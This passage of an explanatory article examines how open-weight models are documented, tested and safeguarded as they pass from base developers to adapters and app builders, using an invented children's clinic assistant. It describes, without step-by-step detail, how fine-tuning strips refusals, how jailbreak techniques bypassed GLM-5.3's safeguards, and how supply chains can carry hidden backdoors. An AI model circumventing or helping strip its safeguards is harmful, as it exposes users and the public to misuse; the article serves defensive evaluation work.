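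- **Operational safety evaluation** reports what the model did in tests. The template asks about direct harmful requests, indirect wording, role-play and pressure over several turns, with separate checks for medical, legal, self-harm and child-safety topics. It also asks whether anyone tested the model again after changing it.

Further sections cover intended uses, known failures, untested areas, a contact for safety concerns and a notice to people who make derivatives. Benchmark scores are optional because Chae and colleagues consider a model's history more informative.

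After reading the earlier cards and spending an evening testing, the hobbyist could fill in the card for her merged model as follows. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry for the clinic derivative |
|---|---|
| Intended uses | Plain explanations of health topics |
| Unsuitable uses | Dosage advice; use with patients without supervision |
| Base model | The company's model, version 1.0 |
| Merging and other changes | Average of the university's medical fine-tune and a plain-language fine-tune; then compressed to 4 bits per weight |
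| Influence of other models | Medical dialogues: none known, people wrote them. Plain-language data: unknown |
| Training data | Link to the dialogues; no record that a doctor or pharmacist checked them. The company's data is not public |
| Alignment provenance | Company: refusal training, source of feedback not published. University and hobbyist: no safety training |
| Tests after the changes | 20 direct requests for help misusing medicines. Base model refused 19, merged model 13 |
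| Medical content | Gives doses when asked; seldom refers users to a professional; accuracy not tested |
| Resistance to deliberate tricks | Not tested |
| Known gaps | Children's doses; languages other than English |
| Contact | The hobbyist's address, no promised response time |

The firm can learn from the card that the model gives doses, that it was trained on unchecked medical dialogues and that it refuses less often than the base model. This doesn't reveal the wrong dose, but the firm could then ask a pharmacist to test the assistant, or block dosage questions altogether.

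The template covers the dialogues less well than other models. It lists many ways one model can influence another, but for ordinary training data it provides a few tick boxes and a link to a data card. The medical checks cover whether the model adds disclaimers, avoids prescribing, refers people to professionals and corrects misinformation. None of them tests whether the doses the model gives are right. The hobbyist would have to think of that herself and list it under known gaps.

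Self-reporting is another weakness. Chae and colleagues accept that developers have an incentive to describe their models too favorably, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosts. They also leave open how to measure whether better documentation reduces misuse. In the clinic example, a simple test could in principle give some firms the hobbyist's original page and others the completed safety card, then compare how many in each group check the doses before selling the assistant.

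### What volunteers can reasonably write

The hobbyist may have merged and compressed the model in an afternoon. Completing the whole template would take her longer, and she earns nothing from either task. If a host required the template, she might stop publishing or tick boxes at random. Random ticking would be worse for the firm, because it would then rely on tests that never happened.

A related objection is that compulsory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, cost a lot and inform few people. Chae and colleagues reply that those failures involve ordinary consumers, whereas model cards are for technically capable readers. That is a fair point about the firm, but it doesn't reduce the hobbyist's work.

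Derivatives could document only their changes, which the template partly allows. Someone who adapts a model may refer to the base model's card instead of copying it, but must add their own changes to the heritage and alignment sections. A hobbyist would then need to write only a few lines and include two links, provided the links point to fixed versions. Mamirov and colleagues note that developers often update a model without updating its documentation, so "the latest card" may describe a different model from the one she used.

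Test results can't be passed down in this way. Even a complete and accurate list of the university's changes would not have included the weakened refusals. The template therefore calls for adapters to repeat the safety evaluation after any significant change and to spot-check the main safety scenarios after any fine-tuning.

A small spot check is feasible, but it is only weak evidence of safety when it finds no failures. If a model wrongly answers a share *p* of dangerous requests, the chance that *n* independent test requests reveal no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 requests, a model that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with the same confidence, the hobbyist would need about 300 requests with no failures. Her 20 requests are enough to reveal a large drop, such as the one from 19 refusals to 13, but not to certify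 the model for patients.

Software can do some of the writing. The program that merges the models already has the names of the input files and the method, and could add both to the card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a language model to reorganise existing cards, which would help with the 947 section names. Software can also check for gaps. Mamirov and colleagues had language models score the public documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. But a program with only the files and the existing cards can't determine whether a pharmacist read the dose table.

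The volunteers could have answered that question in one sentence, and the hobbyist only had to write "not tested." It seems reasonable to expect that much from unpaid contributors, and more from the university, which has medical colleagues to ask, and from the company, which could publish its test questions. The firm has the strongest reason to pay for a full evaluation, since it earns money from the assistant and is the only one that knows parents will use it. If the cards it receives are blank, it can still test the model itself before selling it.

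## Identifying and testing risks in a model that others will change

Before the firm can test its assistant, it has to decide what to test for, and no single party in the clinic's chain can list every risk. The company knows only what its base model can do, the university only what its training changed, and the firm only what parents will ask.

Identifying the risk that matters most to the clinic requires all three kinds of knowledge. The model answers dosage questions, nobody qualified has checked the doses it learned, and parents will act on the answers. The firm comes last in the chain, so it is best placed to combine these facts, provided the earlier parties have written down what they know.

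### Misuse, accidents and inherited flaws

Tse and colleagues divide the risks that open release makes worse into deliberate misuse and accidents, in which nobody intends harm. Someone who removes a model's refusals in order to get help with a crime is misusing it. The university's training weakened the refusals by accident.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that developers who build on an open model inherit its weaknesses. These inherited flaws can also be counted as accidents, but it helps to list them separately because one flaw can cause failures in many products at once.

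| Kind of risk | In the clinic's chain | Who could find it first | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone removes the refusals and asks for help misusing medicines | The company | Remove the safeguards in a laboratory and measure what the model can do |
| Accident | Training on the dialogues weakens the refusals | The university | Put the same requests to the model before and after training |
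| Inherited flaw | The wrong dose passes into models trained on the dialogues | The volunteers | Have a pharmacist read the table |

If forty firms built products on the university's model, forty pharmacists might each find the same wrong dose, when the volunteers would have needed only one pharmacist to find it.

The three kinds of risk can also combine. If a university accidentally weakens a model's safeguards and then publishes the model, malicious users gain access to a model that refuses fewer requests. An inherited flaw can also be deliberate. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains give a single party more opportunity to plant a harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it.

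### A range of possible derivatives

Even without foreseeing the dialogues, the company could have expected somebody to fine-tune its model. Tse and colleagues therefore ask base developers to assess a range of possible derivatives before release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that no mechanism exists for testing derivatives before people use them, and that the models in use differ more from the tested model with each generation.

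No developer can test every derivative. If there were only five kinds of change (fine-tuning, merging, quantization, distillation and adding retrieval) and people used each at most once, there would still be 325 possible sequences, since the order can matter. That count doesn't include different choices of data.

The developer has to pick a few versions to represent the rest. One should be the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make. Others should resemble what ordinary downstream developers are likely to make, such as a medical fine-tune or a compressed copy.

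Deciding how capable an attacker to assume takes judgement. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tricks; skilled developers with one powerful machine; professional teams; and actors with resources like those of the original developer. Assessing each group on its own would be a mistake, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download.

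### The worst case for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of it themselves. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs the trainer wants.

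One round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible in two fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and expert material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

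They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

- **Biology.** The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing.
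- **Cybersecurity.** Training made little difference, and every version scored below o3. In simulated computer networks all the models failed every task unless they received hints. On professional-level puzzles, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75% of them.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. The company then released the original model.

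The comparison had errors in both directions. The researchers did not give rival open models the same treatment, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

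The cybersecurity result covered only one model, and open models have advanced since. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

Few developers test this way. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight release whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four approaches to evaluation suited to open release. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against these approaches. One family met all four, and most met none.

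### The safety gap

The OpenAI study required a laboratory's budget. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, offers free software for studying the same question at lower cost. The paper defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

One estimate of dangerous capability multiplies a model's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions that require weapons-relevant knowledge by the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. A model scores near zero if it knows a lot but always refuses, or if it always complies but always gets the answer wrong.

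Researchers tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. With safeguards in place, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance reached as much as 95%, while accuracy hardly changed.

Suppose that the smallest and largest models both comply with 5% of requests with safeguards and 95% without them. Their scores with safeguards are almost the same, at 0.03 (0.55 × 0.05) and 0.04 (0.85 × 0.05), but without safeguards they are 0.52 and 0.81. A developer who tests only the guarded versions would find the two models about equally safe, although the larger one is much more dangerous once somebody has removed its safeguards.

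The score is rough. Each question has four options, so a model with no relevant knowledge that answered every question would still score about 0.25 by guessing. Accuracy on harmless questions may also overstate how well a model can answer dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, though the gap widened with model size in both. Removing safeguards by further training usually lowered the rated quality of the models' answers to ordinary questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. Another method, which edits the weights without training, left quality almost unchanged.

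### When harmless training weakens safety

Nobody at the university was trying to remove the model's safety training, but Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that this kind of accident is possible. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the finding, fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it.

Later research has extended the result. Tse and colleagues cite work on "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. In that work, training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated some of the leading methods. Casper and colleagues list merging, pruning (cutting out parts of the network) and quantization among other changes that can impair safety, and the hobbyist did two of these in one afternoon.

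The Llama results suggest a reason. If safety training mostly changes whether a model answers, not what it knows, then later training that rewards answering could easily counteract it. In the volunteers' dialogues, the doctor answers every question because the questions came from real patients, so a model can train on thousands of these exchanges without a single example of refusal. This plausibly explains the clinic's case, though other datasets may weaken safety training in other ways.

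How much safety a model loses depends on the data, the settings and the model, so the university can't look up the figure. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit includes harmless training sets of 50 and 1,000 examples, all with safe answers, for measuring this loss. Their 95% figure is the highest compliance they found across all removal methods, and a medical fine-tune might lead to much lower compliance.

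The university can measure how far refusals fell after its own fine-tuning by putting the same few hundred requests to the base model and the fine-tuned one. The company could also help by fine-tuning its base model on several ordinary datasets before release and publishing how far refusals fall. OpenAI's worst-case study measured what a determined attacker could achieve, so it would not have shown the university the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

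### Marginal risk

Once a developer knows how dangerous an altered model could be, it has to decide whether to release the original. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes high-level agreement that this decision should depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and other technologies already allow. For example, a new model adds little risk by explaining something that a library book and three existing models already explain.

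This is a sensible test, and it keeps people from blaming open models for information that anyone could find anyway. It led OpenAI to also ask whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

The strongest objection to judging models by their marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous skills, and experts agree that 70 is too high. Ten developers release models in turn, each scoring two points more than the last. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the tenth model scores 70.

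Bengio and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues both raise this objection, and the latter advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. A fixed ceiling on absolute risk would stop the tenth release. But if one developer ignores the ceiling, the others can argue that holding back no longer protects anybody, and judged by marginal risk, they would be partly right. A ceiling therefore works only if most developers of capable models respect it. Marginal risk also gives developers a reason to let someone else release first, since the first release sets the baseline for the rest.

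The choice of baseline can decide the result. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, but it was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. Comparing gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent would have made it look safer still, even though attackers can't download ChatGPT Agent and remove its safeguards.

For accidents, the right baseline is often what people used before the model, rather than other models. At the clinic, this means comparing how often parents get wrong doses from the assistant with how often they got them from the leaflets and the nurse on the telephone. The base model could fail that comparison even if it adds no dangerous knowledge to what is already available.

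### Four dimensions and three zones

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI asks developers to judge four things together. It was written for frontier models and severe harms, but the same questions are useful at the clinic.

| Dimension | What a developer considers | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, under what rules and with what oversight | A chat window for parents, with no nurse reading the answers |
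| Threat source | Who or what could set off the harm, including human error and faulty data | A wrong number in a table, and a parent who trusts it |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without added safeguards, including after others have altered it | It gives precise doses when asked |
| Societal resilience | How well people and institutions can withstand the harm and recover | A pharmacist might notice the dose, if the parent asks one |

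The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what the society can absorb. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement instead of giving a formula. They say this judgement should be stricter for open release, because more people can alter downloadable weights and use them in more places. A capability that is tolerable behind a closed developer's controls may therefore be too dangerous in an open model.

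Resilience is the hardest dimension to apply. Under the framework, the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. A country that screens orders for synthetic DNA, for example, can tolerate more biological knowledge in a model than one that doesn't. But once a developer publishes weights, they are available everywhere. Tse and colleagues leave open whether the developer should judge the model by the resilience of the average country or of the least prepared one.

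The judgement puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if others strip out the model's safeguards, and the developer may publish the weights with documentation and a way to receive feedback. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosts take further measures. The developer might first give access to vetted researchers, or offer the model through its own service while it decides whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model is found to be in the red zone after its weights are public, only other parties and society at large can still act to limit the risk.

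*Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes release tiers based on demonstrated safety and the circumstances of use. Tse and colleagues give GLM 5.3 as an example of staging. Citing dual-use risks, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and finally published the full weights. The same model later attacked Firefox in Epoch AI's report. Staging gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make the published weights less capable.

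Tse and colleagues also match the amount of testing to how capable a model is compared with the best closed ones. Models that surpass those would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while models well below the frontier would need only simplified checks. This saves effort in testing for misuse, but it would be a poor guide to testing for accidents, because the hobbyist's compressed model is the one that talks to parents even though it is far below the frontier.

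### What should trigger a new test

A test result goes out of date when the model or its setting changes. Tse and colleagues list five changes after which a developer should test the affected parts again:

- the training data;
- the methods used to train the model after its initial training;
- the architecture;
- the model's ability to use tools or act as an agent;
- the way the developer releases it.

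Tse and colleagues wrote this list for a developer changing its own model. The university's fine-tuning falls under the first two items. Merging and compression fit the list less well, though elsewhere Tse and colleagues include both among the changes that worst-case analysis should cover. For an application builder, the list should also include new instructions, new documents for retrieval and a new group of users. If the clinic starts offering its assistant to care homes, the model's weights stay the same, but a test on parents' questions no longer covers everyone who uses it.

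Retesting everything after every edit would be wasteful. Testers need to ask only one question about opening times after a leaflet's opening time is corrected, but they need to run the whole set of test questions on a new model file. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same balance in EU law, where a regulator must get meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden.

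### Who tests the derivatives

Casper and colleagues describe testing thousands of public models as an open problem. The models differ in design, new ones appear constantly, and adversarial tests require costly extra training for each one. Platforms that host models already struggle to find ones that break the platforms' content rules.

A host could start by testing the most popular models. The top 200 account for about half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so testing them would cover a lot of use with modest effort, though it would probably miss a hobbyist's model. A download count also doesn't distinguish a student's experiment from a copy that serves a thousand patients, so the host would do well to also test models whose cards mention medicine, law or children.

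Automated auditors may help. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that reads the training data, queries the model before and after fine-tuning, and rates the risk that the training was malicious. Its designers built it for companies that let customers fine-tune models on their servers. A host could try something similar on the university's model, because the dialogues and both sets of weights are public. The agent might detect that refusals had dropped. It would be less likely to detect the dose, because the dialogues don't look malicious. For a merge, it would have no training data to read.

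In practice, whoever changes the model has to do most of the work of identifying and testing risks, with the base developer supplying reusable test questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixed model versions, repeatable attack tests, and a public record of how testers derived their figures. The party that offers the model to users also needs to run its own test.

### A retesting plan for the clinic

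The following plan gives each party a test it could afford. The numbers are invented.

| Change | Who tests | What they test | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | The company | Dangerous skills with and without safeguards; refusals after three ordinary fine-tunes | Delay the release, or stage it |
| Training on the dialogues | The university | 300 requests for help misusing medicines, put to both models; a pharmacist's check of the dose table | Correct the data and train again |
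| Merging and compression | The hobbyist | 20 of the same requests, put to both parent models and the result | Publish the drop and warn against clinical use |
| Leaflets, instructions and chat window | The firm | Children's doses for every drug in its list; questions that no leaflet answers | Do not launch |
| New model file | The firm | The full set again | Keep the old file |
| New leaflets or users, or a complaint | The firm | The affected questions, plus a small fixed set | Withdraw the affected function |

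The firm should ask the assistant about every drug because a sample would probably miss the error. Suppose the assistant might discuss 200 drugs and gives the wrong dose for one of them. A random sample of 20 drugs has a 90% chance of missing that one. A pharmacist could check all 200 answers in a little over three hours, at one minute each.

Even then, asking about each drug once may not be enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If it gives the wrong dose half the time, asking once misses the error half the time. Asking five times misses it about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), if the answers are independent. That makes 1,000 answers, but a program could compare them with the pharmacist's own list of doses and pass on only those that differ.

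The firm could do all this without help from anyone earlier in the chain, but its plan still depends on somebody noticing a change. If the volunteers correct their table next month, the firm's copy of the model will keep giving the old dose, and none of the firm's triggers will prompt it to check.

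## Dividing safeguards among the parties

A test can reveal that the clinic's assistant gives a wrong dose, but only a safeguard can keep that dose from reaching a parent. The parties can provide very different safeguards. The company can choose what its base model learns. The firm can have a nurse approve every answer about medicines, which the company can't do.

These measures differ in safeguard durability, meaning how well they still work after others have changed the model. A safeguard built into the weights is copied along with them, although later training can weaken it. Such training doesn't weaken a filter or an approval step outside the weights, but the next party has to install it separately.

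### The fifteen strategies of 2024

Partnership on AI and GitHub made the first detailed attempt to assign safeguards to parties along the chain at a 2024 workshop. For each of 15 strategies, participants marked which parties should be primarily responsible and added a question mark where a role for another party "merits exploration". The detailed descriptions list most of these other parties as secondary actors.

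| Stage | Strategy | Primary actors | Secondary actors, marked for exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Source and filter training data responsibly | Base developer | Adapter |
| Prevent | Evaluate safety and misuse, with outside help | Base developer | Adapter, application builder |
| Prevent | Disclose that content is AI-generated | Base developer, application builder | None |
| Prevent | Give later parties guidance and tools | Base developer | Adapter and, in part, host |
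| Prevent | Publish a responsible-use licence | Base developer | None |
| Prevent | Moderate hosted models | Host | None |
| Prevent | Add safety measures for the particular use | Adapter, application builder | None |
| Prevent | Release in stages | Base developer | None |
| Prevent | Build durable safeguards into the model | Base developer | Adapter |
| Prevent | Add a digital signature or fingerprint | Base developer | None |
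| Detect | Monitor misuse, unintended uses and feedback | Base developer, application builder | Adapter, host |
| Detect | Open channels for reporting incidents | Base developer, host, application builder | Adapter |
| Respond | Enforce consequences for breaking the rules | Host, application builder | None |
| Respond | Plan for withdrawals and incidents | Base developer, host | Adapter |
| Respond | Follow standards for transparency reports | Base developer, host, application builder | None |

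The base developer has a primary role in 12 of the 15 strategies, the application builder in six, the host in five and the adapter in one. The adapter is also a secondary actor in all seven strategies that list secondary actors, so workshop participants recognized that adapters mattered but did not settle what their responsibilities were. In the clinic's chain, adapters introduced the wrong dose and weakened the refusals. Partnership on AI cites Meditron, a medical version of Meta's Llama, as an example of an adapter's work, and expects that adapters may need closer attention from policymakers as their part of the chain matures.

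The table records what the workshop's participants thought in 2024 about who should act. It doesn't show that the measures work, and Partnership on AI leaves open which party is best suited to carry out some of them.

In later work, Tse and colleagues conclude that open release shifts mitigation to decisions made before training and to hosts and other parties. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), however, puts more weight on the application builder. The paper, which came out of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners convened by Mozilla and Columbia University, treats safety as at least as much a property of the system as of the model.

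These positions are compatible because they concern different dangers. Someone who wants to misuse a model can bypass the application builder and run the weights directly, so only measures taken before release can hinder them. A parent at the clinic uses the application the firm has built, so the firm's safeguards can protect them.

### Filtering the training data

The earliest safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Only the party that trains the base model can do this for the original weights, though dataset makers can help by screening what they publish, and those who adapt the model can screen the data they add. When Partnership on AI described this safeguard in 2024, it focused mainly on abusive images, hate speech, personal data and copyright. The idea that filtering might also make an open model harder to misuse gained most of its support later.

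The main experiment is in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with material related to biological threats filtered out. A quick search for suspicious terms flagged documents, which a trained classifier then checked. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats.

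The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by existing methods applied after training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents.

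Careful curation and filtering of training data is probably the safeguard most likely to survive open release. The July 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes it as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold harmful knowledge it still has, whereas a filtered model has much less of that knowledge to reveal if someone gets it to answer.

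But a model can use information that was filtered out of its training data. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information along with the question, the filtered models could still answer. A search tool or a folder of scientific papers can also supply it. It is less clear whether a filtered model would find the right papers by itself. Experts search their own field better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

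In their worst-case study of gpt-oss, by contrast, OpenAI's researchers found that the form of filtering they examined was ineffective. It is hard to tell why the two studies disagree, because developers seldom publish how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do so. OpenAI's researchers also gave their model a web browser for the biology tests, which may have made up for gaps in its knowledge.

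Casper and colleagues reviewed the wider research and conclude that filtering works better for a whole field of science or engineering than for a narrow topic or a behaviour such as toxic language. It may work badly for hacking, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. Casper and O'Brien worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and this review, but the review covers the unfavourable results fairly.

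A filter of this kind would also have missed the wrong dose, because it screens for dangerous subjects and a table of children's doses belongs in a medical dataset.

### Training that resists later changes

The base developer can also train the finished model so that its safeguards are hard to remove. It can repeatedly tamper with the model during training and reward versions that stay safe, or it can make the model unlearn dangerous knowledge. If either method worked well, the university could have fine-tuned the company's model on the dialogues without losing the model's refusals.

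The protection is weak so far. Casper and colleagues report in their March 2026 review that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone the leading safety-training and unlearning methods. Researchers who propose stronger methods often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack these defences, the best ones last around several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

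The number of training steps a safeguard withstands is also a poor measure of how much it deters anyone. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. This applies to filtered models too. The attacker also has to find suitable training data, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. Withstanding a few hundred steps might be useful against a hobbyist with no harmful intentions, but it wouldn't be much protection from a professional team.

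In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still described durable safeguards as an unsolved technical problem. They mention newer work that places selected capabilities in separate modules during the original training, so the developer can leave those modules out of the release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. The approach is attractive because it would be as durable as filtering and still give trusted users the full model.

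A more unusual proposal is to teach a model false information about dangerous procedures. Casper and colleagues list unwanted side effects among the difficulties. Developers who build on the model could also inherit the false information without knowing it.

A simpler option is for adapters to mix examples of suitable refusals into their own training data, test the result, and try again if the safeguards have weakened. Partnership on AI says adapters "could seek to preserve or augment" the developer's safeguards, which is a modest request. Doing so probably matters more for preventing accidental damage than the base model's ability to resist a determined attacker.

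### Filter models shipped with the weights

Meta publishes a guard model, Llama Guard, for others to build into their applications. A base developer can ship such a filter alongside its model's weights, an adapter can tune the filter for a particular field, and an application builder can switch it on. Because the filter has its own weights, it can catch an obviously harmful request even when fine-tuning has weakened the main model's refusals.

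Safeguards are most likely to be lost when one party hands a model to the next. The hobbyist merges two sets of weights and uploads the result, but neither set includes the guard model. Unless she adds the guard model to her page, the firm may never learn that it exists.

Partnership on AI listed content filters in 2024 under "durable model-level safeguards". Casper and colleagues later left external filters out of their survey of safeguards specific to open models because users can disable them so easily. The 2024 category was too broad because it combined filters, which the next person can simply leave out, with changes to the model's weights, which take work to remove.

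Application builders who rent a closed model often get filters as part of the service, while those who use open models have to choose and connect their own. François and colleagues report that the available tools duplicate one another and often don't work together, which makes them more expensive to use. A small firm might reasonably give up on adding filters. A base developer could help by publishing a working example with the filter already connected, so that builders who start from it would have to choose to remove the filter.

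General-purpose filters would still miss many of the clinic's problems. "Give 50 ml twice a day" isn't abusive, violent or illegal, and a filter can flag it as dangerous only if it is given the drug and the child's weight. The firm can more easily build a filter that sends every question about a dose to a nurse, whether or not the model's answer would have been right.

### Staged release and the case of GLM-5.3

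Only the base developer can stage a release. The early stages let the developer watch how people use the model and fix problems before publishing the weights. But Partnership on AI notes that someone could leak the weights first.

Researchers have looked for arrangements between fully open and fully closed release. A developer can give users most of a model and keep some layers on its own server, but attackers have reconstructed small hidden portions. A developer can also encrypt the model so that it runs only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues found that existing encryption methods of this kind could practically handle only tens of millions of parameters, whereas GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

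GLM-5.3 is the best-documented recent case of staged release. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. A Concordia AI researcher told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI later wrote its framework for open models together with Z.AI.

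Z.AI had partly trained for this ability. Axios reports that the company let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, and Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the skill "developed faster than we expected". On one set of 869 hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. The two models share a base model, and all the improvement came from later training.

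Z.AI presented the release as fair to defenders, arguing that open-source programmers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, as Baptista and Chen reported in August. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield." It also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

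Anthropic disagreed about the protections. Writing for the company on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Z.AI had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but conceded that defenders could also benefit.

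Z.AI says it added several layers of protection. Baptista and Chen list screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only where someone runs them alongside the model, and Z.AI can require that only in its own service. Refusal training is the only layer distributed with the weights, and it is the most vulnerable to later changes.

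The model card gives results on 16 benchmarks, with detailed notes on how Z.AI ran them, but doesn't describe any of the three layers. Someone who builds a product on the downloaded model would not learn from the card that she has to replace two of those layers.

Anthropic's comparison with Claude also partly reflects that users can't remove a closed model's filters. If GLM-5.3 had refused every request in the tests, a skilled team could still have trained the refusals away. Better refusals would mostly have stopped people without the skill or equipment to do that, who may well be the largest group. Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Z.AI competes with it by publishing weights.

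Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.AI's restrictions were temporary, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI still require organisations to register for their models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was not yet among them, but if its gap was similar, the two-week delay lengthened it by roughly a tenth. The ledger listed about nine vulnerabilities per project, and two weeks is not long for a volunteer to repair that many and persuade users to install the new version.

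The delay also couldn't affect models that were already public. Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Its cyber skills resembled those of a closed model released in February.

Outside tests support Anthropic's view of the capability. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Evidence of actual harm is harder to find. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out in a reply that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model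 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

That is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but it isn't very strong, because victims can take months to notice an attack and an attacker who runs the model on his own computer leaves no record with Z.AI. Simulated attacks show what a model can do, but not how often anybody does it. Staging seems to have given some defenders a short, useful head start.

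### Controls in the product

The application builder decides what the model may read, what it may do, and whose approval it needs. These controls don't depend on how well earlier parties did their work. If the model has no access to patient records, it can't disclose them, even if someone has badly damaged its safety training.

This matters more once a model acts as an agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks. Suppose the firm lets its assistant book appointments and request repeat prescriptions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues set out ten principles for agents, and several translate directly into controls for the clinic:

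- **Least privilege.** The assistant can see free appointments but not diagnoses, and it can draft a prescription request but not send it.
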